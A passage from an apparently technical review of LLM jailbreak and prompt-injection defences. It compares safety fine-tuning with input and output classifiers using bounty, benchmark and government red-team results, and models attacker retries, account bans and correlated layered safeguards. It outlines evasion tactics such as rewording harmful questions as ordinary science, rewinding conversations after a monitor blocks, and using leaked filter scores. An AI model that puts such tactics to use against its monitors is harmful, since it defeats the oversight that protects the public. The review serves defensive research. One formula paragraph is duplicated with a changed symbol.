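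Li and colleagues published 537 of the successful conversations as MHJ, the human-written collection that several of the studies above use as a test. Newer open models remain vulnerable to these scripted conversations. *TRACE* reports results for three models before and after safety fine-tuning on 400 examples, all single-turn. It also attacks the same models with X-Teaming, which adapts to their replies.

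| Model | MHJ scripts, before → after training | X-Teaming, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 63.1% → 15.6% | 88.7% → 44.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.0% → 22.8% | 91.8% → 34.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 63.7% → 17.1% | 95.0% → 76.7% |

The two columns use different graders, so small differences between them mean little. But the difference is large for Qwen-3.5-9B, where training cut successful attacks by nearly three quarters on fixed scripts but by only about a fifth with the adaptive attacker. A good score on MHJ therefore shows that a model resists conversations people wrote for other models in 2024, but not necessarily that it resists an adaptive attacker. The training also raised Llama-3.1-8B's false refusal rate on XSTest from 5.5% to 17.2%.

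### Adaptive attacks on trained models and on filters

In a 2026 USENIX Security paper, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences. Three retrain the model and four put a separate filter around it. The other five add instructions to the prompt or rely on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes inputs, learns how close each came to succeeding, and revises the most promising ones. In some experiments a language model made the revisions, and in others reinforcement learning also updated the attacking model. People did this by hand in a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

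Only some of the defences are meant to stop jailbreaks. The others address prompt injection, in which someone other than the user plants instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email or a calendar entry. The results for the trained defences were:

| Trained defence | Attack it is meant to stop | Success claimed for fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
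| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | Near zero | 100% | None |
| StruQ | Prompt injection | Near zero | 100% | None |
| MetaSecAlign | Prompt injection | 2% | 96% | Took part |

Nasr and colleagues tested all four filters against prompt injections from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents. They used 80 scenarios and allowed up to 800 queries in each. The next table gives the results with Llama-3.3 70B as the guarded model. MetaSecAlign is a retrained version of the same model, so the table's last row gives the closest available comparison between the two kinds of safeguard. The fourth column leaves out scenarios in which the attack never succeeded.

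| Safeguard | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 100% | 14 | 57% |
| PromptGuard | 35% | 99% | 22 | 58% |
| Protect AI | 31% | 94% | 22 | 29% |
| Model Armor | 33% | 82% | 22 | 51% |
| PIGuard | 1% | 61% | 45 | 31% |
| MetaSecAlign, no filter | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |

Under adaptive attack, the filters did somewhat better than MetaSecAlign, the retrained model, with an average attack success rate of 84% compared with 96%. Only Model Armor and PIGuard did better than MetaSecAlign. Three of the four filters hardly stopped even the fixed attack, so the test does not show that strong filters fail once the attacker adapts. PIGuard stopped more of the fixed attacks, but it also kept the agent from finishing nearly half of the ordinary tasks that the agent could otherwise complete. Nasr and colleagues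 doubt that the filters would keep their small advantage if developers tuned them to an acceptable false alarm rate.

One set of results combines the two safeguards. With PIGuard added, the attack succeeded in 64% of scenarios against MetaSecAlign and 61% against ordinary Llama, a difference that could easily be chance. With Model Armor, it succeeded in 82% against either model. MetaSecAlign's retraining did not lower the success rate, but it raised the median number of queries from 45 to 93 with PIGuard and from 22 to 70 with Model Armor. This helps developers who want attacks to take more effort, even if they still succeed.

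These results don't show whether safety fine-tuning or transcript monitors work better against jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers was the only one of the seven defences tested against jailbreaks, and none of the filters was. Nasr and colleagues also warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defences. The filters' task may also have been harder than a jailbreak monitor's. In one scenario, the planted text asks the agent to send a friendly email, which is wrong only because the user never asked for it. Instructions for making a chemical weapon are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a jailbreak monitor has more evidence of harm in the text itself.

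The attacks on filters also differed from the multi-turn attacks in the rest of the evidence because each attempt was a single piece of planted text, though the attacker adapted between attempts. After each attempt, the attacker received the filter's confidence score, which a chatbot user would not normally see. Three of the four filters are small classifiers built on BERT, a language model from 2018.

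Human testers were the strongest attackers overall. Testers and the automated search both attempted the same 29 scenarios. At least one tester succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares many people with a single run of the search. Of the three testers who attempted all 29 scenarios, one succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

Most individual submissions failed, and their success rates are weak evidence of how well the filters work. In the PromptGuard challenge, attacks on five of the six models succeeded more often with the filter than without it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate was 23.8% with the filter and 9.3% without it. PromptGuard is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Participants varied in skill and chose how often to submit, which could easily produce gaps of this size.

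Nasr and colleagues draw a lesson from image classifiers, where training against a fixed set of attacks also failed to generalise. The training that worked generated new attacks against the current model at every stage. Bullwinkel and colleagues take this approach with language models by training attackers and defenders jointly.

### More turns or more attempts

A five-turn conversation gives the attacker five chances to obtain a harmful reply, so a study that counts success at any turn may be measuring persistence more than the effect of the conversation. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) argues that the fair comparison for such a study is a single-turn attacker who gets as many attempts as the conversation has turns.

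This affects how to interpret results like those of *AutoAdv* (2025), an automated attack that succeeded 35% of the time with one turn and 86% with five. These two rates aren't enough to tell whether the increase came from the conversation or from having more attempts. Five independent attempts at 35% would succeed 1 − 0.65⁵ = 88% of the time, so retries alone could explain the whole increase. But if 35% of the requests always worked in a single turn and the rest never did, five separate attempts would still succeed only 35% of the time, and the whole increase would be due to the conversation.

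Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, reran five published multi-turn attacks with equal limits of ten messages to the model, three retries per turn and no restarts. They compared this with each attack's usual settings, which allowed up to 50 messages. They also checked how many successes survived when three automated judges all had to agree. The results for GPT-5 were:

| Attack | Usual settings and judge | Equal limits | Equal limits, three judges |
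|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack looked more than three times as effective as Crescendo under the usual settings, but it was less effective when both ran under the same conditions. X-Teaming's success rate fell by 25 percentage points when it could no longer restart with a new plan. Crescendo's did not fall, so not every multi-turn attack depends on a large budget. Zhang and colleagues also reran Crescendo's single strategy many times with random variation, and it eventually did about as well as X-Teaming's separately written strategies. Because all of these attacks use several turns, the experiments show the value of extra attempts but don't measure what a conversation adds.

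A few studies come closer to that comparison. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), an attacking program learned to make another AI agent misuse its tools. Its peak success rate on the hardest tasks was 73.1% with one message and 77.4% with up to three turns. The single-message attacker had a larger text budget but settled on messages of about 70 tokens, so it was not simply packing a conversation into one prompt.

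*APort Vault* (2026) tested agents that authorise payments. At three of its difficulty levels, 10 of about 38,000 single-turn attempts produced an unauthorised payment, compared with 130 of about 36,000 multi-turn attempts. One technique accounted for 112 of the 130. Without that technique, the totals were 9 for single-turn attempts and 18 for multi-turn attempts. Averaging over all techniques would make a weakness to one kind of attack look like a general weakness to multi-turn attacks.

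Some evidence does suggest that multiple turns in themselves help attacks succeed. *Automating Deception* (2025) compared attacks with and without the earlier conversation. Including it raised the success rate from 53.9% to 64.3% against GPT-5 and from 44.4% to 65.5% against GPT-4o Mini. It made almost no difference against GPT-5 Mini, and Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted nearly all attacks in both conditions. The single-attempt comparison by Song and colleagues, described earlier, also suggests that multiple turns help.

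Other comparisons ran too few trials to settle much. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) found large differences between single-turn and multi-turn versions of its attacks, but it ran each prompt only once, so chance may account for part of the differences. *ADVERSA* (2026) held five conversations each with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Four of the 15 conversations led to a jailbreak, three of them in the first round.

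Extra attempts probably explain much of the advantage that studies report for multi-turn attacks, though the conversation itself adds something for certain models and techniques. A cleaner test would give one attacker ten messages in a single conversation and another attacker ten single-message conversations, with the same requests and judge. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li) covers the second half of this test. Its attacker remembers earlier replies, but the defending model treats each message as a new conversation. Attackers succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on their first message. Because the model has no history that could weaken it, any higher rate must come from retries informed by earlier replies.

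Whether an attack succeeds because of the conversation's context or because the attacker can retry affects which safeguard a developer should improve. Better training on long conversations, or a monitor that reads them, addresses the effect of context. Addressing retries requires a limit on the number of attempts, which neither safeguard provides by itself.

### One chance in a thousand, many times over

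Suppose a safeguard fails on one attempt in 1,000. By the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the failure rate and n the number of attempts, an attacker has a 1% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts, 9.5% in 100, 63% in 1,000 and 95% in 3,000. A program could make 3,000 attempts in a day, so a safeguard that looks excellent in a test may offer little protection against someone who can keep trying.

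Bans change this by limiting n. Suppose a developer closes an account after three flagged attempts. If the monitor flags every failed attempt, the attacker gets three attempts per account and succeeds with probability 1 − 0.999³, or 0.3%. If it flags only some of them, the attacker gets more. Let d be the share of failed attempts that it flags, and assume that successful attempts go unnoticed. The chance that the next event of interest is a flag and not a success is

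q = (1 − p)d / [p + (1 − p)d]

and the attacker succeeds before the third flag with probability 1 − q³.

| Share of failed attempts flagged | Chance of success per account | Accounts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% | 231 |
| 10% | 2.9% | 24 |
| 1% | 25% | 3 |
| None | Approaches 100% | 1 |

Even a monitor that detects only one in ten failed attempts makes the attacker use up two dozen accounts. How much this deters attackers depends on what an account costs and whether the developer can recognise a returning attacker.

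The remedy requires a way to detect attackers. A model with safety fine-tuning can refuse the same person 3,000 times, but each new conversation starts with no record of earlier ones. A developer could count refusals, but a program that recognises and records them is a simple monitor. It would also need to distinguish an attacker from a user whose harmless questions the model wrongly refuses. Attack success rates leave out this advantage of monitors, since a monitor that misses one attack may still catch the attacker's next few attempts.

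False alarms limit how strict a ban policy can be. Anthropic's January 2026 system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. If a monitor wrongly flagged that share of harmless exchanges, a user with 1,000 harmless exchanges would have about a 1.4% chance of collecting at least three flags. A chemist would have a much higher chance than a novelist. Counting only recent flags, or having a person review the account before a ban, would reduce wrongful bans but give attackers more attempts.

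These calculations treat attempts as independent, but some targets stay unbroken however often the attacker tries. In the attack on Llama-3.3 70B with PIGuard, half of the successful searches took 45 queries or fewer. If every query had the same chance of success in every scenario, that rate would leave fewer than one scenario in 100,000 unbroken after 800 queries, but 39% remained unbroken. Nasr and colleagues found that the search usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries, and they suggest that several fresh starts would work better than one longer run.

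In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), retries helped one attack much more than another. The first attack, on Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded on 11.9% of single tries and on 44% of requests when it could use all its permitted queries. The second attack's success rate rose only from 1.67% to 2%. A single additional independent try would have raised it to 3.3%, so its few successes must have fallen on mostly the same requests each time.

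An attacker who learns why one attempt failed, however, has a better chance on the next, and one who finds a universal jailbreak no longer faces odds of one in 1,000. That attacker can also share the jailbreak with others whose accounts have no flags. *TRACE* proves a version of the formula for conversations that does not assume the turns are independent. If each turn has at least a probability p of producing an unsafe reply, given that all earlier replies were safe, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in T turns is at least 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ. But p is hard to know, because a model that has detected signs of an attack may be much safer on the next turn.

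### From isolated defences to a maintained service

Nasr and colleagues do not consider a defence secure in any strong sense if a cluster of ordinary processors running for 24 hours can break it. This is a sound test for claims that a defence makes attacks nearly impossible, and most of the twelve defences failed it. It is much less useful to a developer who wants to know how a defence would hold up against an attacker with limited time and money. Nasr and colleagues themselves recommend filters as a useful but limited layer against unsophisticated attackers.

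Each defence also kept the same weights and thresholds throughout the search, nobody closed an account after a suspicious query, and in the reinforcement learning experiments the attacking model had the methods section of the defence's paper. A company that maintains a monitor can retrain it on the attempts it catches, hide its scores and replace it without notice. Bounty programmes on production classifiers come closer to these conditions. An attack that takes 45 queries when the filter reveals its confidence each time might take anywhere from an afternoon to several months against a service that hides its scores and suspends accounts.

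## Red-teaming of deployed systems that use both safeguards

When a company pays people to attack a model that has both safeguards, an attack succeeds only if it gets past both. The results show how well the safeguards work together, but less clearly how much each one contributes. Much of the published evidence comes from Anthropic, which has run several such programmes and now sells the same model with and without some of its monitors.

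### Anthropic's first bounty and its public demonstration

Sharma and colleagues reported the first programme in January 2025. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. They attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had its usual safety fine-tuning and two classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the reply. They had to find one strategy that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safety training would give. Participants could earn up to $15,000 per report.

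The red-teamers knew the system's architecture, and for most of the programme they could revise a report once after learning which answers had passed. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and only nine contained answers to more than six. When answers had to be fully detailed to count, no report had more than five. The paper's figure of "over 3,000 hours" of red-teaming is cautious, since Sharma and colleagues estimate 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

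This prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, so few people would use it. The bounty is evidence that classifiers can make a universal jailbreak very hard to find, but it doesn't show whether they can do so at a refusal rate users would accept.

The red-teamers tried gradual escalation over many turns, role play, ciphers and splitting a task into harmless-looking parts. The highest-scoring reports mostly relied on simpler methods, either rewording the question until it looked like ordinary science or drawing out very long replies that gained points through length. Sharma and colleagues think these attacks exploited the grading more than the safeguards, because many of the replies were less useful than their scores suggested. Rewording can also defeat both safeguards together, since the model is less likely to refuse a question that looks like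 ordinary science and the classifier is less likely to flag it.

Some well-known universal jailbreaks did not appear in the successful reports, including many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying. These attacks work on models without classifiers even though they state the harmful request openly, which makes it easiest for a classifier to recognise. The monitor therefore probably stopped attacks that would have got past the safety training.

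One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the jailbreak depended on a software bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the output. Unlike a trained refusal, a monitor works only if the software connecting it to the model works.

In February 2025, Anthropic held a public demonstration of the classifiers. It later acknowledged that participants in a bug bounty on the first-generation system had found one universal jailbreak. Anthropic didn't say when, but it was probably during the demonstration, because the January paper reports no universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak, by definition, gets past every active safeguard on most questions in a domain, so this one defeated both the safety training and the classifiers.

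### How much of the protection came from the classifiers

Sharma and colleagues' comparison of the two safeguards, described earlier, used a sample of these red-teamers' prompts. It gives the share that got a harmful answer for four of the six possible combinations:

| | No classifiers | Input classifier | Both classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety fine-tuning | 16% | Not given | Not given |
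| Safety fine-tuning | 14% | 2% | 0.5% |

Taken at face value, training stopped about one successful attack in eight, and the two classifiers stopped 96% of the rest. But the red-teamers had written these prompts to get past classifiers. This probably also lowered the 16% baseline, because questions reworded until they look harmless give a safety-trained model little to refuse.

The automated test of a later version has roughly the opposite bias. Sharma and colleagues built its attacks partly from published jailbreaks, many of them developed to defeat safety training. They also dropped any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safety training, so the success rate against such a model would be close to 100%. According to Anthropic's summary, the attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the safety-trained model and 4.4% of the time once the classifiers were added.

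Safety training therefore stopped about one attack in seven in the automated test, and the classifiers stopped about 95% of the rest. These shares are very close to those from the red-teamers' prompts. One test was harder for the classifiers and the other was probably harder for the safety training, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that the classifiers stopped most of the attacks. However, the guarded models were two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, and a model with better safety training might stop a larger share on its own.

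Neither test shows what would happen if attackers concentrated on one safeguard. Testing that would require separate groups of red-teamers to attack the safety-trained model alone, the classifiers around a model without safety training, and the combination, each with the same time and money. The sampled prompts also include the failed attempts before each success, so 0.5% greatly understates the success rate of an attacker who keeps using a prompt that works.

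Testing the combination missing from the top right of the table, both classifiers around a model with no safety training, would show whether training helps once the classifiers are in place. If about 0.57% of attacks succeeded, training would be stopping one in eight of the attacks that the classifiers miss, the same share it stops without classifiers. If 5% succeeded, training would be stopping nine in ten, far more than the fall from 16% to 14% without classifiers suggests.

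### Four systems with lower refusal rates

The systems Cunningham and colleagues tested for their 2026 paper refuse far less ordinary traffic than the 2025 prototype did. As before, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the system to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per thousand queries | Production traffic refused |
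|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The drop from the first row to the second is the basis for Anthropic's statement that the exchange classifier more than halved successful attacks. With so few vulnerabilities, chance could easily produce a drop of this size. Suppose the two systems were equally vulnerable. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, or 24.5%, so each of the 15 vulnerabilities had a 24.5% chance of turning up there. If X is the number that did, then

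P(X ≤ 2) = Σₖ C(15, k) · 0.245ᵏ · 0.755¹⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.25

The sum runs over k = 0, 1 and 2, and C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 15 vulnerabilities. If the exchange classifier were no real improvement, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about one time in four.

The evidence is somewhat stronger for the three later systems combined, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. The same calculation gives a probability of about 0.045. However, it assumes that queries are independent. One skilled red-teamer can send thousands of related queries and find several vulnerabilities with the same idea, so the true uncertainty is larger. The production system's rate is also uncertain because it had only one vulnerability. Its 95% upper limit is about 0.024 per thousand queries, higher than the rate measured for the oldest system.

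For the two cascades, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers the old questions and marking schemes for practice, and raised the top reward to $35,000. It paid more for universal attacks and less for narrower ones. The practice material should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, but lower pay for partial successes may have led fewer people to report them, so the net effect on the counts is unclear.

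The guarded model also varied. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little for the first two rows, because Sharma and colleagues found that the system's robustness depends largely on the classifiers. That finding rests partly on prompts that red-teamers had written to get past classifiers. The change of model could matter more if the newer model refuses different attacks from the older one.

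Red-teamers did find universal jailbreaks once refusal rates were low enough for ordinary use. Against the input and output classifiers, they found four attacks that got answers to all eight questions at the half-detail standard, after a self-reported average of 27 hours' work. They found one such attack against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Red-teamers worked on the production system for an estimated 1,736 hours and found no attack that met this standard. They found one high-risk vulnerability in that system, which took 30 hours.

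Cunningham and colleagues report that no attack in the bounty got the first cascade to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. They add in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. How many universal jailbreaks a bounty finds therefore depends on who takes part and what tools they have. Finding none is good evidence about attackers similar to the participants, but much weaker evidence about a specialist team.

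### The UK AI Security Institute's experts

One such team works at the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models from the leading AI companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. These jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information about as accurate as what a similar model gives without safeguards.

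The attacks became harder to find. The institute compares two unnamed systems that companies released six months apart. An expert seeking help with biological misuse needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system and more than seven hours to break the later one, about 40 times as long. The two attacks were almost equally effective, with the earlier model complying with 98% of requests and the later one with 89%.

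Several companies introduced stronger monitors around the time of this increase, but the institute also credits safety training, including OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, and faster discovery and repair of universal jailbreaks. Repair alone could account for part of the gap. The 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness. If the developer had already fixed it, the expert would have had to find a new one, even with the same training and monitors. Because the two systems may differ in training, monitors and repair, a single ratio cannot show how much each contributed.

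Comparing jailbreaks of the same model is more informative. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to develop a universal jailbreak for requests unrelated to biology and five hours for biological ones. The model's general ability cannot explain this 30-fold difference, because the weights were the same. Monitors could explain it, because companies often build them for only one kind of misuse, such as biological weapons, and rely on the model's training for other requests. But a developer can also concentrate safety training on biology, and harmful biological requests may be easier to distinguish from harmless ones. It is therefore plausible, but not proven, that monitors had a large effect.

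The institute found little sign that models become more robust just by becoming more capable. Across models from six providers, scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The robustness figures came from a public competition to attack AI agents, so they may not apply equally to requests for dangerous knowledge. The institute adds that a more capable model could sometimes be easier to attack, for example if it can converse in a code or language that a weaker monitor does not understand. Ball and colleagues' theorem about filters with less computing power than the model describes an extreme version of this problem.

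Seven hours is a short time for a safeguard to withstand an expert, although the AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer. In February 2026, the institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation could reduce the human effort per attack even if the number of queries stays high, which would make bans and query limits more important.

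### A price for breaking each company's model

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates effort as the money an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find a universal attack. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, recombined them automatically and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models.

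| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 across all domains; $24 for cyber attacks alone |

This test compares complete products, and FAR.AI uses "safeguards" to cover refusal training, input and output filters, and monitors that read the model's reasoning. The results fit the institute's view that robustness depends on how much a company invests in its defences. They do not show which defence made a product more robust, because a company that spends heavily on monitors probably also spends heavily on safety training.

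The prices are also based on an attacker who puts in little effort. FAR.AI reports that for some models, an expert who learned from what worked could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. $14,000 is therefore a lower limit on the cost of finding an attack by recombining known methods, and an attacker who invents a new method might pay less.

### The same model with and without monitors

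In June 2026, Anthropic released one set of weights as two products. Claude Fable 5 is open to the public, with strong monitors for cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the versions released that November still share an underlying model. Any difference in how the two products respond must therefore come from outside the model, so comparing them avoids the main uncertainty in most of the comparisons above.

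Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June models, a report on their tests before release, contains several results for both:

| Test | Mythos 5, monitors off | Fable 5, monitors on |
|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to harmful single requests | 97.09% | 96.94% |
| Refusals of sensitive but harmless requests | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into attacks | Took full control in over half of 41 environments | Monitors flagged 407 of 410 attempts |

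In the first two rows, the monitors made no measurable difference. The harmful requests covered 16 policy areas, but Fable 5's new monitors cover only a few subjects, so for most of these requests the only safeguard was the model's training. The requests were also mostly direct, and a trained model usually refuses direct requests without a monitor. These rows alone therefore don't show that the monitors are useless.

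On ExploitBench, by contrast, Fable 5 attempted the tasks and often completed them when the monitors were off, so its safety training was no obstacle. When the monitors were on, they flagged over 99% of attempts. For this kind of work, nearly all of Fable 5's protection comes from the monitors. However, nobody was trying to deceive either safeguard, and the model might have been more likely to refuse a user who openly planned a crime. Security professionals do similar work legitimately, which is a good reason not to train the model to refuse it outright.

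The monitors flagged these attempts after an average of 27 turns, out of a maximum of 300. A late flag may still prevent the finished attack, but the model has done some of the work by then. This is similar to the earlier five-turn example with a threshold of 0.8, where the monitor stopped the user from assembling the document but not from collecting its parts.

Anthropic's reviewers also examined how the model alone handled harmful multi-turn conversations. In one test, a simulated user asked for the components of a covert influence campaign as separate technical questions. Mythos 5 declined the later requests, citing what the earlier ones had already assembled. It also resisted attempts to "start fresh" partway through. These examples don't measure a success rate, but they suggest that a recent model can respond to the sequence of requests as well as to the latest message. The reviewers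 also found that the model sometimes gave unnecessary technical detail early on, before the user's purpose was clear.

When Fable 5's monitors flag a request, most interfaces pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of ending the conversation. An attacker then loses access to the stronger model but can continue with the weaker one. The user also learns that a monitor flagged the request, which is useful feedback for an adaptive attacker.

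### Attackers who could work for days

Anthropic also built an automated attacker to test Fable 5's cyber monitors. The attacker, a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without refusal training, had up to 400 turns to get the target model to complete a short offensive task. It could split the task into small pieces, and could rewind or restart the conversation whenever the monitor blocked it. This setup is much closer than a fixed script to an adaptive multi-turn attacker.

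The attacker completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, both with their default cyber safeguards, and 5% against Fable 5. SC Media quotes Anthropic as saying that most of the tasks were simple and unlike real cyber operations. The company had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of its production system on more complex tasks.

The three targets differ in both their weights and their monitors, so the fall from 57% to 5% does not measure the effect of the monitors alone. Running the same attacker against Mythos 5 would isolate that effect. Two other results make it likely that the monitors explain most of the fall. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 gave safe replies to almost the same share of direct harmful requests, 97.46% and 97.09%, so the newer model does not seem to refuse much more. Opus 4.8 also became much harder to attack once Anthropic added monitors similar to those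 of Fable 5. In a public bounty on that combination, about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work produced two jailbreaks for single tasks and no universal one.

Unlike the people in that bounty, Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind a conversation after a block and use fully automated attacks. Rewinding can help an attacker greatly in a long task. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the monitor has an independent 10% chance of catching each one. An attacker who has to stop at the first alarm finishes with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%. An attacker who can undo a blocked step and try again will always finish, after an average of about 22 attempted steps and two alarms. The monitor then gives almost no protection unless the developer counts alarms and closes the account.

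Several outside teams tested the same safeguards, or very similar ones, before release:

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | A few hours | A jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws |
| AI Security Institute | About two more days | Some steps of multi-turn tasks, but no reliable completion of long ones |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days to adapt an attack built for an earlier version | One strategy that exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser |
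| Trajectory Labs | About five days with Boundary Point Jailbreaking | No universal jailbreak; some single-turn answers |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours on ransomware | No success |

Single answers were easier to get than completed tasks. One explanation is that a long task gives the monitor more evidence. 10a Labs observed that the classifiers reacted to risky words and also to the pattern of an operation once enough of its pieces had appeared together. Another possible explanation, from the institute, is that it had to adapt its methods to long tasks in a short testing period. It warned against using its times to compare Fable 5 with other systems, and its testing was still under way when Anthropic released the model.

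Another partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on harmful single-turn requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. Experts at the AI Security Institute needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on similar questions. As in the experiments on isolated defences, resistance to known attacks poorly predicted resistance to people who could adapt. Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and plans to update them when someone publishes a universal jailbreak.

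### Repairing the monitor after release

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that, shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model with a prompt. Anthropic denied that this was a real jailbreak and emphasised the strength of its classifiers. The dispute is partly about what counts as a jailbreak. A prompt can get past the refusals the model learned in training, but the user gets help with a monitored subject only if the classifiers also fail.

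Researchers at Amazon found a more consequential bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. After learning of the finding, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company argues that the bypass was minor because older models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. It adds that it had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and that the bypass let through only requests of that kind.

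By the end of the month, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This took less than three weeks, which shows how quickly a developer can update a separate monitor. However, the new classifier causes more false alarms during routine programming. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, and attackers who adapt to the new classifier may do better.

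In its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model's safeguards raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the model had become better at cyber tasks. It had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity.

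## Measurements of whether layered safeguards fail together

Developers layer safeguards so that each stops attacks the others miss, but red-teaming a complete product does not show whether they do. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that security researchers routinely recommend layers but had not measured whether this was true for any pair of safeguards.

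### What a correlated second layer adds

If attacks get past one safeguard with probability p₁ and past another with probability p₂, the probability that an attack gets past both is

p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two safeguards face the same attack, the probability that both fail is exactly p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are their breach rates and ρ is the correlation between their failures. The product p₁p₂ is the probability if they fail independently, and the second term corrects for overlap. With breach rates of 0.20 and 0.05, the product is 0.010 and the square root is 0.087. A failure correlation of 0.4 gives 0.010 + 0.4 × 0.087 ≈ 0.045, about four and a half times the independent figure.

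| φ | Attacks that get past both | Reduction from adding the 5% safeguard to the 20% one | Reduction from adding the 20% safeguard to the 5% one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 95% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 2.7% | 86% | 45% |
| 0.4 | 4.5% | 78% | 10% |
| 0.46 | 5.0% | 75% | 0% |

At φ = 0.4, a developer who has only the weaker safeguard should still add the stronger one, because it stops more than three quarters of the remaining attacks. A developer who already has the stronger one would gain half a percentage point by adding the weaker one, but would also take on its false refusals.

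φ is hard to interpret without the breach rates. In this example, φ cannot exceed 0.46, because the attacks that get past both safeguards cannot outnumber those that get past the stronger one. If both safeguards had a breach rate of 10%, a φ of 0.4 would mean that 4.6% of attacks got past both, and each safeguard would still stop more than half of the attacks the other missed.

### Shared difficulty is enough to cause overlap

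Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem decades ago. Some of their systems run two or more programs written by separate teams, so that one can act correctly when another fails. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews tests of this approach. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Even so, groups of three versions that decided by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions.

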